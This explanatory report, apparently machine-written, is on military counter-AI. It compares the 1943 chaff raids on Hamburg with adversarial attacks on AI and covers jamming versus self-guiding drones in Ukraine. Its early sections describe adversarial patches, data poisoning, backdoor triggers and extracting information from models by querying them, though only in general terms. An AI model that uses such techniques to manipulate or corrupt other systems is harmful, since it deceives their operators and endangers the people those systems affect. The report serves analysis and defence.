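# Military countermeasures against adversary AI systems, and how they differ from electronic warfare

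## What counter-AI means and what electronic warfare and cyber operations already cover

Counter-AI is military action to deceive, degrade or destroy an adversary's artificial intelligence. Armed forces now use AI to pick out targets in video, steer drones, sort intelligence and advise commanders. Older ways to counter it include destroying the data centre where it runs with a missile, and jamming, which can cut a drone off from the computer that guides it. Newer ones include printed patterns that cause image-recognition software to label a military truck as something harmless.

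Two established military fields overlap with counter-AI. Electronic warfare is the fight over radio waves, light and other electromagnetic energy, and cyber operations take place in and through computer networks. American forces have a written doctrine for each. Whether counter-AI needs its own doctrine depends a good deal on how much of it these fields already cover.

Doctrine is the set of officially taught principles for how a force fights, including who may do what and with which means. It guides commanders but does not bind them tightly. The American manual on electronic warfare, the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Electromagnetic Spectrum Operations* (2020), opens by stating that its contents are official advice and that the commander's judgment is "paramount in all situations". The Joint Chiefs schedule a formal assessment of such manuals about two years after publication and a finished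 revision within five. The 2020 text is still the latest edition open to the public.

### Three meanings of one word

Writers use "counter-AI" for at least three different activities. Jonathan Kwik, a researcher in international law, uses it in *Anti-AI Countermeasures in Warfare* (Lieber Institute, 2024) to mean techniques that exploit weaknesses in an opponent's AI. *Memo to Hegseth*, a Blaze Media opinion piece addressed to the American defence secretary, has the same target. It calls for countermeasures against Chinese AI and puts doctrine and training ahead of equipment.

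Others use "counter-AI" to mean nearly the reverse. A former leader of the CIA's digital work, writing in The Cipher Brief, describes it as a race to protect AI systems from manipulation. The "offensive capabilities" the article calls for are red teams, which play the adversary to find weak points in their own side's systems.

American law falls somewhere between the two. *Establishment of Artificial Intelligence Security Center*, a section of the U.S. defence act for fiscal year 2025, defines "counter-artificial intelligence" as techniques for extracting information about an AI system's behaviour, or for learning how to manipulate it, in order to subvert its confidentiality, integrity or availability. The term therefore refers to the attack, although the section is about defence and tells the National Security Agency (NSA) to set up a centre that would write guidance against such techniques.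 The statutory definition also differs in scope from the military one. It would cover stealing the secrets of a model that goes on working, but probably not bombing the building the model runs in, since that involves learning nothing about the model.

The third meaning is using AI to counter AI. *Counter-AI Offensive Tools and Techniques* (Payne, Friar and Smedley, 2024) was written for an unnamed organisation that had asked a Pentagon information centre about investment in "counter-AI offensive tools". It treats the question as one about hackers who use AI, and concludes that the best response to offensive AI tools is defensive AI tools, typically software that learns what normal network activity looks like and reacts to departures from it.

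From here on, counter-AI means action against an adversary's AI, the first meaning above. The report covers protection of one's own AI only where a source treats the two together.

On 29 September 2026 President Trump signed an executive order, the White House's *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026), directing federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" or "SI" where they used to write "artificial intelligence" or "AI". The order sets no date for the switch and leaves documents already issued unchanged, according to Inside the Suits' *The government stops saying AI* (2026). It applies the existing legal definition of AI to the new term, so "SI" in a Pentagon paper should mean AI of any kind, including the image classifier in a small drone. Giella (2026), in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*, found some agencies still writing "AI"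 in December, and pointed out that developers usually use "superintelligence" to mean a hypothetical intellect beyond human ability. The NSA's website now uses the name *Super Intelligence Security Center* for the centre that Congress wrote into law under the name of artificial intelligence.

### How a model learns, and the pipeline around it

Most of the AI this report covers is machine learning. A machine-learning model is a mathematical formula, *f*(*x*, *w*), where *x* is the input, such as the pixels of a photograph, and *w* is a very large set of adjustable values called weights. The output is a set of scores, such as 0.93 for "tank" and 0.04 for "lorry".

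Engineers collect many photographs and have people label them, instead of writing rules for what a tank looks like. A training program runs each photograph through the formula, measures how far the scores are from the correct label, and shifts the weights slightly to reduce the error. It repeats this until the average error over the training photographs is low. When the model is in use, the weights normally stay fixed, and the formula computes scores for each new picture. Developers train language models, the kind behind chatbots, on the same principle, except that the task is to predict the next piece of a text.

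Training preserves any regularity that lowers the error, whether or not a person would think it relevant. If most of the tanks in the photographs stood in mud, mud may raise the score for "tank". The Lieber Institute article cites a well-known example of how odd these regularities can be. Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology 3D-printed a turtle that looked ordinary to people, but Google's image classifier labelled it a rifle, consistently and with high confidence, even when they rotated it or turned it over.

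The formula shows the two main points where an adversary can interfere, the input *x* and the training examples. The turtle is an adversarial example, an input designed to produce a wrong answer from a model that is otherwise working as built. Corrupting the training examples, known as data poisoning, changes the model's weights and so changes how it later behaves on inputs the attacker never touches. A backdoor is a form of data poisoning in which the model behaves normally until a chosen trigger appears in the input.

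The model is one part of what engineers call the AI pipeline, the chain from sensors and data collection through training to use in the field. For a drone that looks for armoured vehicles, the pipeline starts with video from cameras on earlier flights. Analysts label the vehicles in the video, and engineers train a model on the labelled frames in a data centre, test it, and load it onto a chip in the aircraft. In flight, the model computes scores from the camera's pixels. If the score for "tank" is high enough, the software draws a box on an operator's screen or, in a more autonomous weapon, steers towards the object. The new video then goes back to the analysts for the next round of training.

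Every link in that chain is a possible target. The NSA defines the security of such systems as protecting them from "learning, doing, and revealing the wrong thing". Poisoned data makes a model learn the wrong thing, and an adversarial example makes it do the wrong thing. Queries can make it reveal the wrong thing. The Cipher Brief cites a 2020 paper in which researchers recovered recognisable faces from a facial-recognition model this way. Querying a military model might similarly reveal what its owners had photographed. None of these attacks requires physical damage to hardware.

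### Electronic warfare

Electronic warfare is military action that uses electromagnetic or directed energy to control the electromagnetic spectrum or to attack the enemy. The Joint Chiefs of Staff have called it "electromagnetic warfare" since 2020, though the older name is still common. They define the spectrum as running from radio waves through infrared and visible light to gamma rays, so electronic warfare covers cameras and lasers as well as radios and radars. They divide electronic warfare into attack, support and protection.

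Electromagnetic attack is the use of electromagnetic energy against people, facilities or equipment to degrade, neutralise or destroy the enemy's ability to fight. Jamming prevents or reduces the enemy's use of the spectrum, and intrusion inserts false energy into a transmission path to deceive or confuse. An attack can also be passive, with no transmitter. The Joint Chiefs give the example of chaff, thin metal strips that return confusing radar echoes. Missiles that home in on radar transmitters also count, as does directed energy, which the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), following the Pentagon, describes as concentrated electromagnetic energy used in place of kinetic force. Directed-energy weapons include lasers and high-power microwaves, and the Joint Chiefs list the control modules of unmanned aircraft among the things they may disable. American doctrine therefore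 already covers the use of a microwave weapon to burn out the chip that carries a drone's AI model.

Electromagnetic support searches for sources of electromagnetic radiation so that a commander can recognise, avoid or target a threat. The same antenna may also serve signals intelligence, and the two activities differ in who controls the antenna and for what purpose. Over time, this work helps build an "electromagnetic order of battle", a catalogue of the transmitters and receivers in an area with their locations and operating settings.

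Electromagnetic protection keeps a force's own equipment working, with tools such as radios that hop between frequencies and radars that vary the timing of their pulses. An aircraft that jams the seeker of an incoming missile is also protecting itself, but the Joint Chiefs class this as defensive attack because it denies the enemy use of the spectrum. They also provide for "reprogramming", which means changing equipment and tactics when the enemy changes, and for "wartime reserve modes", which are settings that a force keeps secret until war because an enemy who knew them in advance could neutralise them.

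### Cyber operations

The equivalent manual for cyber operations is Joint Publication 3-12. The Pentagon revised it in December 2022, and the new version is unclassified but restricted to holders of a Defense Department access card, according to DefenseScoop's *New DOD doctrine officially outlines and defines 'expeditionary cyberspace operations'* (2023). The last public version dates from 2018. The main definitions are available in secondary sources. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* on cyberspace operations defines them as the use of cyberspace capabilities chiefly to achieve objectives in or through cyberspace.

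That definition is circular without a definition of cyberspace. In its cyber doctrine, the U.S. Air Force defines cyberspace to include the internet, telecommunications networks, computer systems and "embedded processors and controllers". The last item matters for AI weapons because it makes the chip inside a drone part of cyberspace, even if the drone never connects to a network.

Offensive cyber operations project power by applying force in and through cyberspace, and must be authorised in the same way as operations on land or at sea. Defensive operations protect the Pentagon's own or other friendly cyberspace by passive and active means, and can take place inside or outside the Pentagon's networks. The Congressional Research Service (2023) lists a third category, the everyday work of designing, building, configuring and securing those networks.

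An offensive cyber operation depends on access to the target. The 2022 manual warns, in passages that DefenseScoop published, that gaining access can take significant time and that closed networks may require a team to get physically close. Approval has also been slow because for years only the highest levels of government could grant it, though they have since delegated some of that authority. An adversarial pattern painted on a vehicle needs no such access, because the enemy's own camera brings it into the system. The Cipher Brief article says such an attack "requires no hacking whatsoever".

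The boundary between electronic warfare and cyber operations is unsettled, and the boundaries of counter-AI are probably no clearer. The Joint Chiefs of Staff list delivering data payloads for cyber operations as one use of electromagnetic attack systems. In 2023 Major General Paul Stanton, then commander of the Army Cyber Center of Excellence, told DefenseScoop that a study would have to determine where electronic attack ends and cyber begins.

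### What each countermeasure exploits

Countermeasures exploit something the enemy depends on. In electronic warfare, that is the electromagnetic spectrum. According to the Congressional Research Service, modern forces fight over it because they need it to communicate, navigate and find each other.

| Countermeasure | What the target depends on | Existing field |
|---|---|---|
| Smoke screen | A clear line of sight | Concealment, arguably electronic warfare |
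| Jamming a drone's control signal | A radio link | Electronic warfare |
| High-power microwave burst | Unshielded electronics | Electronic warfare |
| Breaking into a network to alter training files | The integrity of stored data | Cyber operations |
| Misleading pictures left online for the enemy to collect | Outside data that nobody has checked | None clearly |
| Printed pattern on a vehicle | Associations learned from data | None clearly |

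Several of the methods in the table could disable the same drone, but only those in the last three rows are counter-AI in the strict sense, meaning that they exploit a model's reliance on learned data.

A printed pattern works by a different mechanism from conventional jamming, although the wording of the Joint Chiefs' definition of jamming could cover it. That definition includes the deliberate *reflection* of electromagnetic energy to reduce an enemy's effective use of the spectrum, and a painted panel reflects visible light. Chaff, a conventional form of jamming, puts real echoes into a radar receiver regardless of the software behind it. With a printed pattern, the camera records the scene accurately and the error arises afterwards, in the model's weights, so a pattern that defeats one model may do nothing to another trained on different pictures. To design one, an attacker needs to know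 something about the model or a similar one, not just the camera's wavelength.

Dependencies also shift as each side adapts. Kwik's Lieber Institute article gives a small example from Ukraine, where the defenders built an acoustic system to locate low-flying Russian drones, the Russians muffled the drones, and the Ukrainians had to adjust their detection algorithms. Jamming causes a larger shift. As forces get better at cutting the link between a weapon and its operator, designers have a stronger reason to let the weapon steer itself, which Brookings' *AI in the aether* calls a "technical imperative for greater autonomy". A drone that finds its own target has no control link to jam in the final approach and relies instead on its camera and on what its model learned in training.

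## Chaff over Hamburg in 1943

Chuck de Caro, who once researched information warfare for the Pentagon, wants the United States to write a doctrine of AI countermeasures. In a March 2025 opinion article for C4ISRNET, he took as his model the strips of metallised paper that British bombers dropped over Hamburg in July 1943 to disrupt German radar. The British called the strips "Window", and they are now called chaff. De Caro argues that misleading data could do to an enemy's language model what the strips did to German radar. Historians have documented the raids and the German recovery from them in detail, so readers can check how far the comparison holds.

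### Why a strip of paper looks like a bomber

A radar sends out short radio pulses and picks up the echoes. The delay of an echo gives the distance to the object, and the direction of the antenna gives its bearing. In 1943 the echo appeared as a mark on a screen, and a human operator decided what had caused it.

German night defences relied heavily on one type of radar, the Würzburg, which aimed anti-aircraft guns and searchlights and guided night fighters. The Germans had divided the approaches to their territory into boxes about 20 miles wide. In each box, one Würzburg followed a bomber while another followed a fighter, and a controller on the ground talked the fighter pilot towards the bomber. For the last stretch, the fighter crew used a small onboard radar, the Lichtenstein.

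The Würzburg worked at about 560 megahertz, or 560 million cycles a second. Wavelength is the speed of light divided by frequency:

λ = 300,000,000 ÷ 560,000,000 ≈ 0.54 metres

Half the radar's wavelength is about 27 centimetres, and a metal strip of that length reflects the radar's pulses very strongly. The wave's electric field pushes electrons along the strip and reverses direction every half cycle. The surge of charge takes almost exactly half a cycle to run from one end of the strip to the other, so it turns back just as the field reverses, and each push adds to the last. The current builds up, and the strip acts as a small aerial that sends the radar's signal back. In a much shorter strip, the timing is wrong and little current flows.

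Radar engineers express the strength of an echo as an area. A common approximation for a half-wave strip tumbling at random is 0.15λ², or about 0.04 square metres here, some ten times the surface of the strip. The strips weighed very little even in a bundle, and two thousand of them give roughly 86 square metres. That fits a former bomber navigator's rule of thumb in the Royal Air Force Historical Society's *Journal 28* (2003) that 2,000 strips produced the echo of one heavy bomber.

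The strips did not have to be an exact length. The Lichtenstein used a wavelength of 61 centimetres, and strips of about 27 centimetres degraded both radars, according to O'Dell's *To What Extent Did Royal Air Force Employment of Electronic Warfare Contribute*. One size of strip therefore interfered with the guns, searchlights, ground controllers and the fighters' own sets.

### Sixteen months of waiting

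R. V. Jones, a physicist who worked in British air intelligence, had suggested something like chaff in 1937. In The Independent's *Obituary* of the physicist Joan Curran, Jones recalled that the radar wavelengths of the time would have required wires at least ten feet long, hung from balloons. German radars later turned out to use a wavelength of about 50 centimetres, which made a light, slow-falling strip possible. In 1941 Jones persuaded Frederick Lindemann, Churchill's scientific adviser, to allow trials. Curran ran them at Swanage in late 1941 and early 1942 under Robert Cockburn, testing everything from wires to leaflets. The British eventually chose a foil strip 25 centimetres long and one or two centimetres wide, according to Purbeck Radar, a local history group, though other accounts give lengths of up to 30 centimetres. Churchill credited Lindemann and a Dr Jackson in his own account,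 which doesn't mention Curran.

The Chiefs of Staff approved Window in April 1942 but reversed their decision after Lindemann, by then Lord Cherwell, pointed out that the strips would also confuse the airborne radar in British night fighters if the Germans copied the idea. The argument lasted sixteen months. The official historians, Webster and Frankland (1961), have little patience with it in *The Strategic Air Offensive Against Germany 1939-1945*, and point out that Window was soon common gossip in the air force and even inspired a cartoon in the *Daily Mirror*. By October 1942 British intelligence was certain that the Germans understood the principle, but the head of Fighter Command still objected to using Window. Sir Arthur Harris, the head of Bomber Command, sent a deputy to the decisive meeting that November, and the deputy did not press for its use.

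By the spring of 1943 the balance had shifted in favour of using Window, the British name for chaff. Between 1 April and 14 July the British lost 858 bombers, while the Germans appeared to have lost 27. Sir Charles Portal, the head of the air force, estimated that Window would have saved about 230 of the British aircraft, and 16 German ones if the Germans had used it too. The Chiefs of Staff still held it back until the invasion of Sicily was under way. At a last meeting on 15 July, the minister responsible for civil defence wanted to take the question to the War Cabinet. Churchill said it was too technical for the Cabinet and took responsibility for the decision himself.

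Churchill defended the timing as about right in *"Window" Reduces Bomber Losses*, a newspaper extract from his memoirs. British engineers did use the delay to make their own radars harder to confuse, but Portal's figures make the last few months of it hard to defend.

The Germans had reasoned in much the same way. They tested their own strips in 1942, and the results so alarmed Hermann Göring, the head of the Luftwaffe, that he stopped the work. According to O'Dell, he even banned experiments to find a defence, in case the secret reached Britain.

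### The losses over Hamburg

On the night of 24 July 1943, 791 bombers set out for Hamburg. Their crews dropped one bundle of chaff strips a minute on the way in and out, about 92 million strips in all. The historian Alfred Price calculated that on radar this looked like a force of 11,000 aircraft. Searchlights swept the sky aimlessly, and German gunners, with no usable radar data, fired barrages in the general direction of the raid.

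| Night (1943) | Bombers sent | Failed to return | Loss rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24–25 July | 791 | 12 | 1.5% |
| 27–28 July | 787 | 17 | 2.2% |
| 29–30 July | 777 | 27 | 3.5% |
| 2–3 August | 740 | 30 | 4.1% |
| All four | 3,095 | 86 | 2.8% |

Most of these figures are Webster and Frankland's. Their narrative gives 30 losses for the third raid, but their total and percentage imply 27, the number in the Royal Air Force Historical Society account.

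The RAF lost 6.1% of the bombers it sent on the last six heavy raids on Hamburg before Window, and 4.7% in the campaign against the Ruhr that spring and early summer. At the older Hamburg rate, it would have lost about 48 aircraft on the first night, so Window may have saved around 36. The Air Ministry calculated two days later that Window had saved 78, but that figure does not follow from the percentages in the same document.

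The strips caused only part of the difference. Hamburg lies near the coast, so the bombers spent little time over Germany, and thunderstorms disrupted the fourth raid. Over the longer period from late July to mid-November, Bomber Command lost 4.1% of its sorties in major attacks on Germany, compared with 4.7% in the Ruhr campaign. Many of the later targets had fewer guns than the Ruhr towns, which would have lowered losses anyway, but the flights were generally longer, which should have raised them.

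Mosquitoes were an accidental control group. These fast light bombers flew too widely dispersed to shelter in a cloud of strips, and their loss rate rose over the same period while that of the heavy bombers fell. This is decent evidence that Window worked, although it does not show how many aircraft it saved.

Chaff also made it much easier to destroy the city. Losses rose from one raid to the next, as they usually did when bombers kept returning to the same target. But they started so low that Bomber Command could attack Hamburg four times in ten days and still lose a smaller share of its aircraft than in the Ruhr campaign. The attacks killed about 40,000 civilians.

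### How the Germans adapted

The Germans took three days to make their first adjustment. On 25 July, during a raid on Essen, they realised what the strips were. By the second Hamburg raid, on the night of 27 July, their controllers had stopped trying to guide each fighter to a single bomber. Instead, they broadcast a running commentary on the course and height of the whole bomber stream, and pilots flew into the stream and looked for targets by eye. The clouds of strips helped the pilots by marking the bombers' route. On the third Hamburg raid, the fighters probably made nearly a hundred interceptions.

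The Germans adopted new tactics within weeks. In one, called Wild Boar, single-seat fighters hunted over the city by the light of fires and searchlights. It worked in clear summer weather, but the Germans lost many aircraft in landing accidents because the fighters had no equipment for flying blind. In another, called Tame Boar, twin-engined fighters joined the bomber stream and attacked along its whole route. The Germans first used it in strength on 17 August, when the British attacked the rocket site at Peenemünde and lost 7% of their force.

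Engineers worked on the radars in the meantime. Strips lose their forward speed almost at once and then drift with the wind, whereas a bomber keeps moving. An object approaching at speed *v* shifts the frequency of the echo by

Δf = 2*v* ÷ λ

A strip drifting towards or away from a Würzburg at 10 metres a second shifts the frequency of the radar's echo by about 37 cycles a second. One German filter accepted only shifts between 200 and 700, a range too high to include the strips, which corresponds to objects moving towards or away from the radar at roughly 190 to 680 kilometres an hour. By January 1945 the Germans had ordered 1,000 of these filters but had fewer than 50 in use. An earlier and cruder filter had reached the Würzburgs by the end of August 1943. It cannot have solved the problem, because the strips still protected bombers from radar-aimed guns the following spring. When a gale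 scattered both the strips and the bombers on the night of 24 March 1944, radar-guided guns shot down 50 of the 72 aircraft lost, according to O'Dell.

The more effective answer was a new radar, the SN-2, which worked on a much longer wavelength that the existing strips did not disturb. By early 1944 most German night fighters carried it, and the British did not know about it. German crews had also learned to home in on the bombers' own radar transmissions, which the strips could not hide.

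Losses over Germany climbed to 6.3% in January 1944. On the night of 30 March, over Nuremberg, the Germans shot down 95 of 795 bombers, or 11.9%, the worst rate Bomber Command suffered on a major raid in the war. Churchill's statement that losses never returned to their level before Window is hard to reconcile with these figures. Harris's official despatch, which the Royal Air Force Historical Society reprints in part, is more accurate. It says that losses fell sharply after each new countermeasure, then rose again as the Germans found a way to counter it. The cycle stopped only in September 1944, when the Allied advance overran much of the German warning system.

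### How far the comparison with AI holds

To make Window work, the British needed to know only the wavelength of the German radars, which transmitted every night and could be measured by an aircraft with the right receiver. When a German crew defected to Scotland in May 1943 in an aircraft carrying a Lichtenstein radar, British engineers confirmed that the strips would work against it too. Strips of the same length affected every radar on or near that wavelength, regardless of who had built it or how well its operator was trained. When the wavelength changed, the British could cut strips to a new length once they had identified the new wavelength.

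Trained models have no equivalent of the rule that chaff should be cut to half the radar's wavelength, because the enemy does not broadcast its model's weights. A pattern designed to fool one model sometimes fools another, but no formula predicts when it will. The defender may also be able to respond faster. The Luftwaffe needed months to fit a new radar to its night fighters, while an air force that has retrained its model can, in principle, load the new weights onto a drone between flights.

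It can also be harder to tell whether a countermeasure has worked against an AI system than it was with chaff. On the first night over Hamburg, the British switched off one of their own radio jammers so that they could listen to the German controllers. They heard confusion and panic, and one controller complained of "too many hostiles". A few hours later they could count the bombers that had come home. If an army paints a misleading pattern on its lorries and an enemy drone flies past, the pattern may have fooled the drone's software, or the light may have been poor, or the drone may have been looking for something else. An attacker who poisons training data may not even learn whether the enemy ever used it.

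But this lack of visible effect has an advantage. The Germans adapted within three days because their screens were full of echoes that could not all be aircraft. A model that labels a tank as a lorry with high confidence gives its operators no such warning, so the error could persist for a long time and the trick might outlast Window. However, a commander would take a considerable risk by sending vehicles forward on the assumption that it still worked.

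Britain's fear that Germany would copy Window, which delayed its use for so long, also applies less directly to AI. The Germans could collect strips that had fallen on their fields, cut them to suit British radar and drop them from their own bombers. An enemy that captured a lorry with an adversarial patch on it would learn that such patches were in use, and its engineers could use the patch to retrain their model against it. The patch might not fool the models of the army that made it, though anyone could use the general method.

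The C4ISRNET article's comparison is weakest where it describes radar as a way of extracting patterns from a very large database, because a 1943 radar did not learn from the echoes it received. Window worked by overloading the radar operators, and its effect ended when the strips reached the ground. Polluted training data would instead have to change what a model learns, and success over Hamburg is not evidence that this would work.

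The administrative history is more applicable to AI countermeasures. In April 1943, a year after the Chiefs of Staff first approved Window, officials discovered that factories were making too little of it and in the wrong size. An automatic launcher was another eighteen months away, so a member of each crew had to push the bundles out by hand. Nobody below the prime minister had been able to settle who could authorise the use of Window, or when. In Germany, Göring kept the principle so secret that his engineers, who had known it for more than a year, had no defence ready when the strips fell over Hamburg.

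## Jamming and self-guiding drones in Ukraine

Window gave British bombers a few months of relative safety before the Germans changed their radars and tactics. In Ukraine, both sides have gone through the same cycle with drones several times since 2022. Jammers brought down drones that depended on a radio link, so engineers built drones that can finish an attack without one, a shift Brookings had predicted. Electronic warfare stops working at roughly this point, when the drone no longer needs the link.

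One Ukrainian attack allows a rough comparison of remote-controlled and self-guiding drones under jamming. According to The New York Times' *The Dawn of the A.I. Drone* (2025), a pilot tried twice to hit a Russian drone team in warehouses near the border village of Borysivka with ordinary remote-controlled drones, but Russian jammers stopped both. A second pilot then flew a Bumblebee, a drone from a venture led by Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google. He selected the building on his screen and switched control to the software. The Bumblebee lost its radio link during its descent but still hit the building's wall.

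### How jamming cuts the link

Most small attack drones in the war are first-person-view (FPV) drones, whose pilots wear goggles and steer by live video. An FPV drone normally needs one radio link to receive the pilot's commands and another to send video back. A receiver can pick out a signal only if it is strong enough compared with the noise on the same frequency, so a jammer broadcasts noise on that frequency until the receiver loses the signal.

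A jammer near the target has an advantage because the drone flies toward it and away from the pilot. In open air, a radio signal weakens with the square of the distance it travels. Suppose the pilot is 10 kilometres away and a jammer of equal power sits on the target. When the drone is 200 metres from the target, the jammer's signal reaches it (10,000 ÷ 200)² = 2,500 times as strongly as the pilot's. Directional antennas and radios that hop between frequencies reduce this advantage, but it grows as the drone gets closer. Noise on the video frequency interferes with the pilot's receiver instead, and the picture breaks up.

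A fairly small jammer can therefore protect a tank. The fullest public account of the contest between jammers and drones is *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, by Kateryna Bondar of CSIS, a Washington think tank. It draws on dozens of interviews with Ukrainian officers and drone makers, and describes portable Russian jammers that protect a radius of 200 to 300 metres and much larger, generator-powered ones that cover wide areas. Ukrainian jammers also frequently interfere with Ukrainian drones, according to Colonel Vadym Sukharevskyi, who commanded the country's drone forces at the time.

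### How spoofing misleads satellite navigation

Long-range drones such as the Shahed, an Iranian design that Russia builds under the name Geran, can fly to a set of coordinates by satellite navigation. The drone's receiver times the signals from several satellites to calculate its distance from each one, then uses those distances to compute its position. The signals are very faint when they reach the ground, so a jammer can easily drown them out.

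Spoofing replaces navigation signals with imitations that are slightly stronger and have altered timing. A shift of one microsecond changes a measured distance by 300 metres. The receiver then computes a false position, and the autopilot steers the drone towards the wrong place. Although this deceives a machine, it is electronic warfare rather than counter-AI in the strict sense, because the receiver has no trained model to fool.

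Both sides now use cameras to get round jamming. Ukraine's defence ministry describes drones that compare the roads, rivers and contours below them with satellite images in their memory (Euromaidan Press, 2026). Russia has a similar module called Susanin. *Автономна далекобійна зброя РФ*, a Ukrainian study of Russian autonomous weapons by Molfar Intelligence Institute and AIN, found it in the Geran-4, the Geran-5 and a cheap winged drone called the Molniya. American Tomahawk cruise missiles matched images of the ground in the 1980s, but according to the study, a computer the size of a credit card can now do the job.

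### Flying the last 500 metres alone

Terminal guidance is onboard software that steers a drone through the last part of its flight. With the VGI-9, one of the most widely used Ukrainian systems, the pilot first flies manually and watches the link strength on the screen. If jamming begins too early, the pilot can switch on a cruise control that holds height, speed and direction, so the drone passes through the jammed area instead of falling. Once the pilot has found the target, a lock-on function hands control to the software.

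The software then searches each new video frame for the target, measures how far it is from the point the drone is heading for, and turns the drone to close the gap. In the TFL-1, a module made by the Ukrainian company The Fourth Law, one algorithm tracks the target and another flies the drone, while a neural network keeps redrawing the target's outline.

Suppose a drone flying at 20 metres a second loses its link 500 metres from a truck. The distance is realistic, since Defence Connect's *The Fourth Law announces successful results* gives it as the stretch over which the TFL-1 takes control. The drone must fly alone for

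500 ÷ 20 = 25 seconds

In that time a truck moving at 10 metres a second covers 250 metres. A drone that held its course would miss by a wide margin, so the software has to find the truck again in every frame, about 750 times at 30 frames a second. At this stage even a working link can lag by two to three seconds, according to Bondar's interviewees, and the drone flies another 40 to 60 metres during the delay.

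The pilot needs a link only until lock-on, so a jammer can't stop the drone if it locks on from outside the jammer's range. NORDA Dynamics, another Ukrainian company, makes a module called Underdog. Early versions could lock on from 400 metres, and by the summer of 2025 the range was 2,000 metres. A jammer would need about (2,000 ÷ 250)² = 64 times the power to extend its protective radius from 250 metres to 2,000, other things being equal. The stronger jammer would be harder to carry and easier for the enemy to locate, and it would disrupt more friendly drones.

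But a self-guiding drone depends on its camera for those 25 seconds, and drones vary in how much they also depend on a trained model. In a NORDA test, the pilot could have locked the drone onto the van he was sitting in. A tracker like that follows whatever patch of the picture the pilot selects, so a painted pattern that changes a vehicle's label from "tank" to "lorry" may not affect it. Other systems use learned categories. A Ukrainian pilot told Reuters (Pavlov and Hunder, November 2025) that his system had been trained on motorcycles, cars "and so on" and would adjust to a car even when he had placed the marker well away from it. His system is therefore a possible target for counter-AI in the strict sense.

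### How often the drones hit

Nearly all the public figures come from people who make, buy or fly the drones. CSIS has the best-known comparison. Nover, in GZERO Media, repeats an older comparison that an unnamed Ukrainian official gave to Reuters in 2024. UAS Vision's *$100 AI Upgrade Gives Ukrainian FPV Drones Last-Meter Accuracy in Heavy Jamming* gives the early results for the TFL-1. DroneXL (2026) takes its figure for the Bumblebee from the New York Times investigation.

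| Origin of the figure | Pilot alone | With onboard guidance |
|---|---|---|
| CSIS, drawing on interviews | 10–20% | 70–80% |
| Ukrainian official, 2024 | 30–50% | 80% (a prediction) |
| First trials of the TFL-1 | not given | 10 of 10 |
| Ukraine's Nemesis brigade, TFL-1 in combat | not given | about half of the first 20 |
| Bumblebee, from the New York Times | not given | over 70% |

The CSIS figures are not fully consistent. The paper puts the improvement at three to four times, but a rise from 10–20% to 70–80% could be anywhere from 3.5 to 8 times. It also gives skilled pilots a success rate of 30 to 50%, which would make the improvement for them much smaller. A "hit" may mean only that the drone landed within what operators call a reasonable radius, which is enough to damage a tank but not necessarily to destroy it.

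The Nemesis result is probably the most informative because it comes from a user in combat, but the sample is very small. With success in half of 20 flights, the true rate could be anywhere from about 30 to 70%. The drop from ten out of ten in trials is not surprising, because trials can be easier than combat. In the NORDA test that The New York Times watched, the drone chased a single slow car across open fields in daylight. The Fourth Law says its module multiplies successful hits by two to four, or in some statements two to five. Defence Matters found no independent test data behind the two-to-four claim.

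An officer in the Ukrainian brigade that flew the Bumblebee at Borysivka told The New York Times that AI drones tend to be brittle and less accurate than weapons under skilled human control. This is compatible with the better hit rates, because the software can do worse than a good pilot with a clear picture and still do better than one who has lost the video feed. AI guidance seems likely to double the hit rate of an average crew under jamming, but the evidence for a fivefold gain is much weaker.

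Use of these drones has grown quickly. Breaking Defense (2025), citing Bondar's research, reported that only about 10,000 of the nearly two million drones Ukraine ordered in 2024 definitely had AI guidance. By the end of 2025, NORDA alone had delivered more than 50,000 modules. *Ukraine uses more than 10,000 Hornet loitering munitions in Russia strikes* (Rozouvan, 2026) cites a defence source who said in September 2026 that Ukraine had used that many Hornets in three months and that most of the strikes relied on AI guidance. The Hornet, made by the same company as the Bumblebee, has a range of more than 200 kilometres.

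### Russian drones that choose a target

Russia's V2U, a small winged drone that appeared at the front in spring 2025, can navigate and attack without an operator. Euromaidan Press' *Russia's new V2U AI drone hunts Ukraine's best weapons* calls it "essentially impossible to jam", which is true only when it flies autonomously. A pilot can also fly it over a mobile phone network, according to Long War Journal's *Ukrainian intelligence details Russia's new V2U autonomous loitering munition* (2025).

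In March 2025 Bondar wrote that true autonomy was not yet present on the battlefield. By 2026 she had concluded that Russia had probably used a fully autonomous system in combat, which she discusses in CSIS's *Unpacking Russian Military AI with Kateryna Bondar*. On 6 July 2026 a Molniya drone with an experimental AI targeting system killed three civilians near a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia. The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026) shows the computer from such a drone, an Nvidia Jetson Orin. Ukrainian investigators believe that the software chose the final target. According to Tu.no's *Russland tester fullstendig KI-styrte angrepsdroner, mener Ukraina* (2026), the drone hit a wall before it reached the petrol station, and the debris killed the three people. A drone that is free from jamming can therefore still be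 inaccurate.

### Drones on a cable

Fibre-optic drones solve the jamming problem without AI. The drone unreels a thin glass fibre behind it that carries commands and video as light, so there is no radio link to jam. In Ukraine's National Guard, the share of drones in use that were fibre-optic rose from about a fifth to 70% by September 2026, according to Vivdych (2026), in *20% to 70%*. Russia has also bought them in quantity and has had trouble getting enough. The Institute for the Study of War, an American research group, believes that Russian developers were probably fitting cables to cheap Molniya drones in the autumn of 2025 to make up the shortage.

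An ordinary fibre-optic drone has no AI model to deceive, because a human pilot watches its video and steers it all the way to the target. The defender can cut the cable, shoot the drone down, catch it or attack the pilot. From a trench, an approaching fibre-optic drone may look much like one with terminal guidance, but a unit with only a jammer and a misleading paint pattern would have no defence against the fibre-optic drone.

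### Nets, guns and interceptors

Defenders have turned to methods that work however the drone is guided. Soldiers string mesh between poles to snag drones, and cover vehicles with nets, grates and welded cages. They don't need to know the enemy's radio frequencies or how the drone's software was trained. Guns are another option, and CSIS found that target-recognition software made gun turrets considerably more precise. Lasers can dazzle a camera or burn through an airframe, and like microwave weapons, they work whether or not the drone has a radio link.

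Smoke can hide a vehicle from the drone's camera and break the lock during those 25 seconds. But the Lupynis-10, an FPV drone with the TFL-1 module, can carry a thermal camera that works at night and in smoke, according to Razomua.media's *FPV at the price of a smartphone*.

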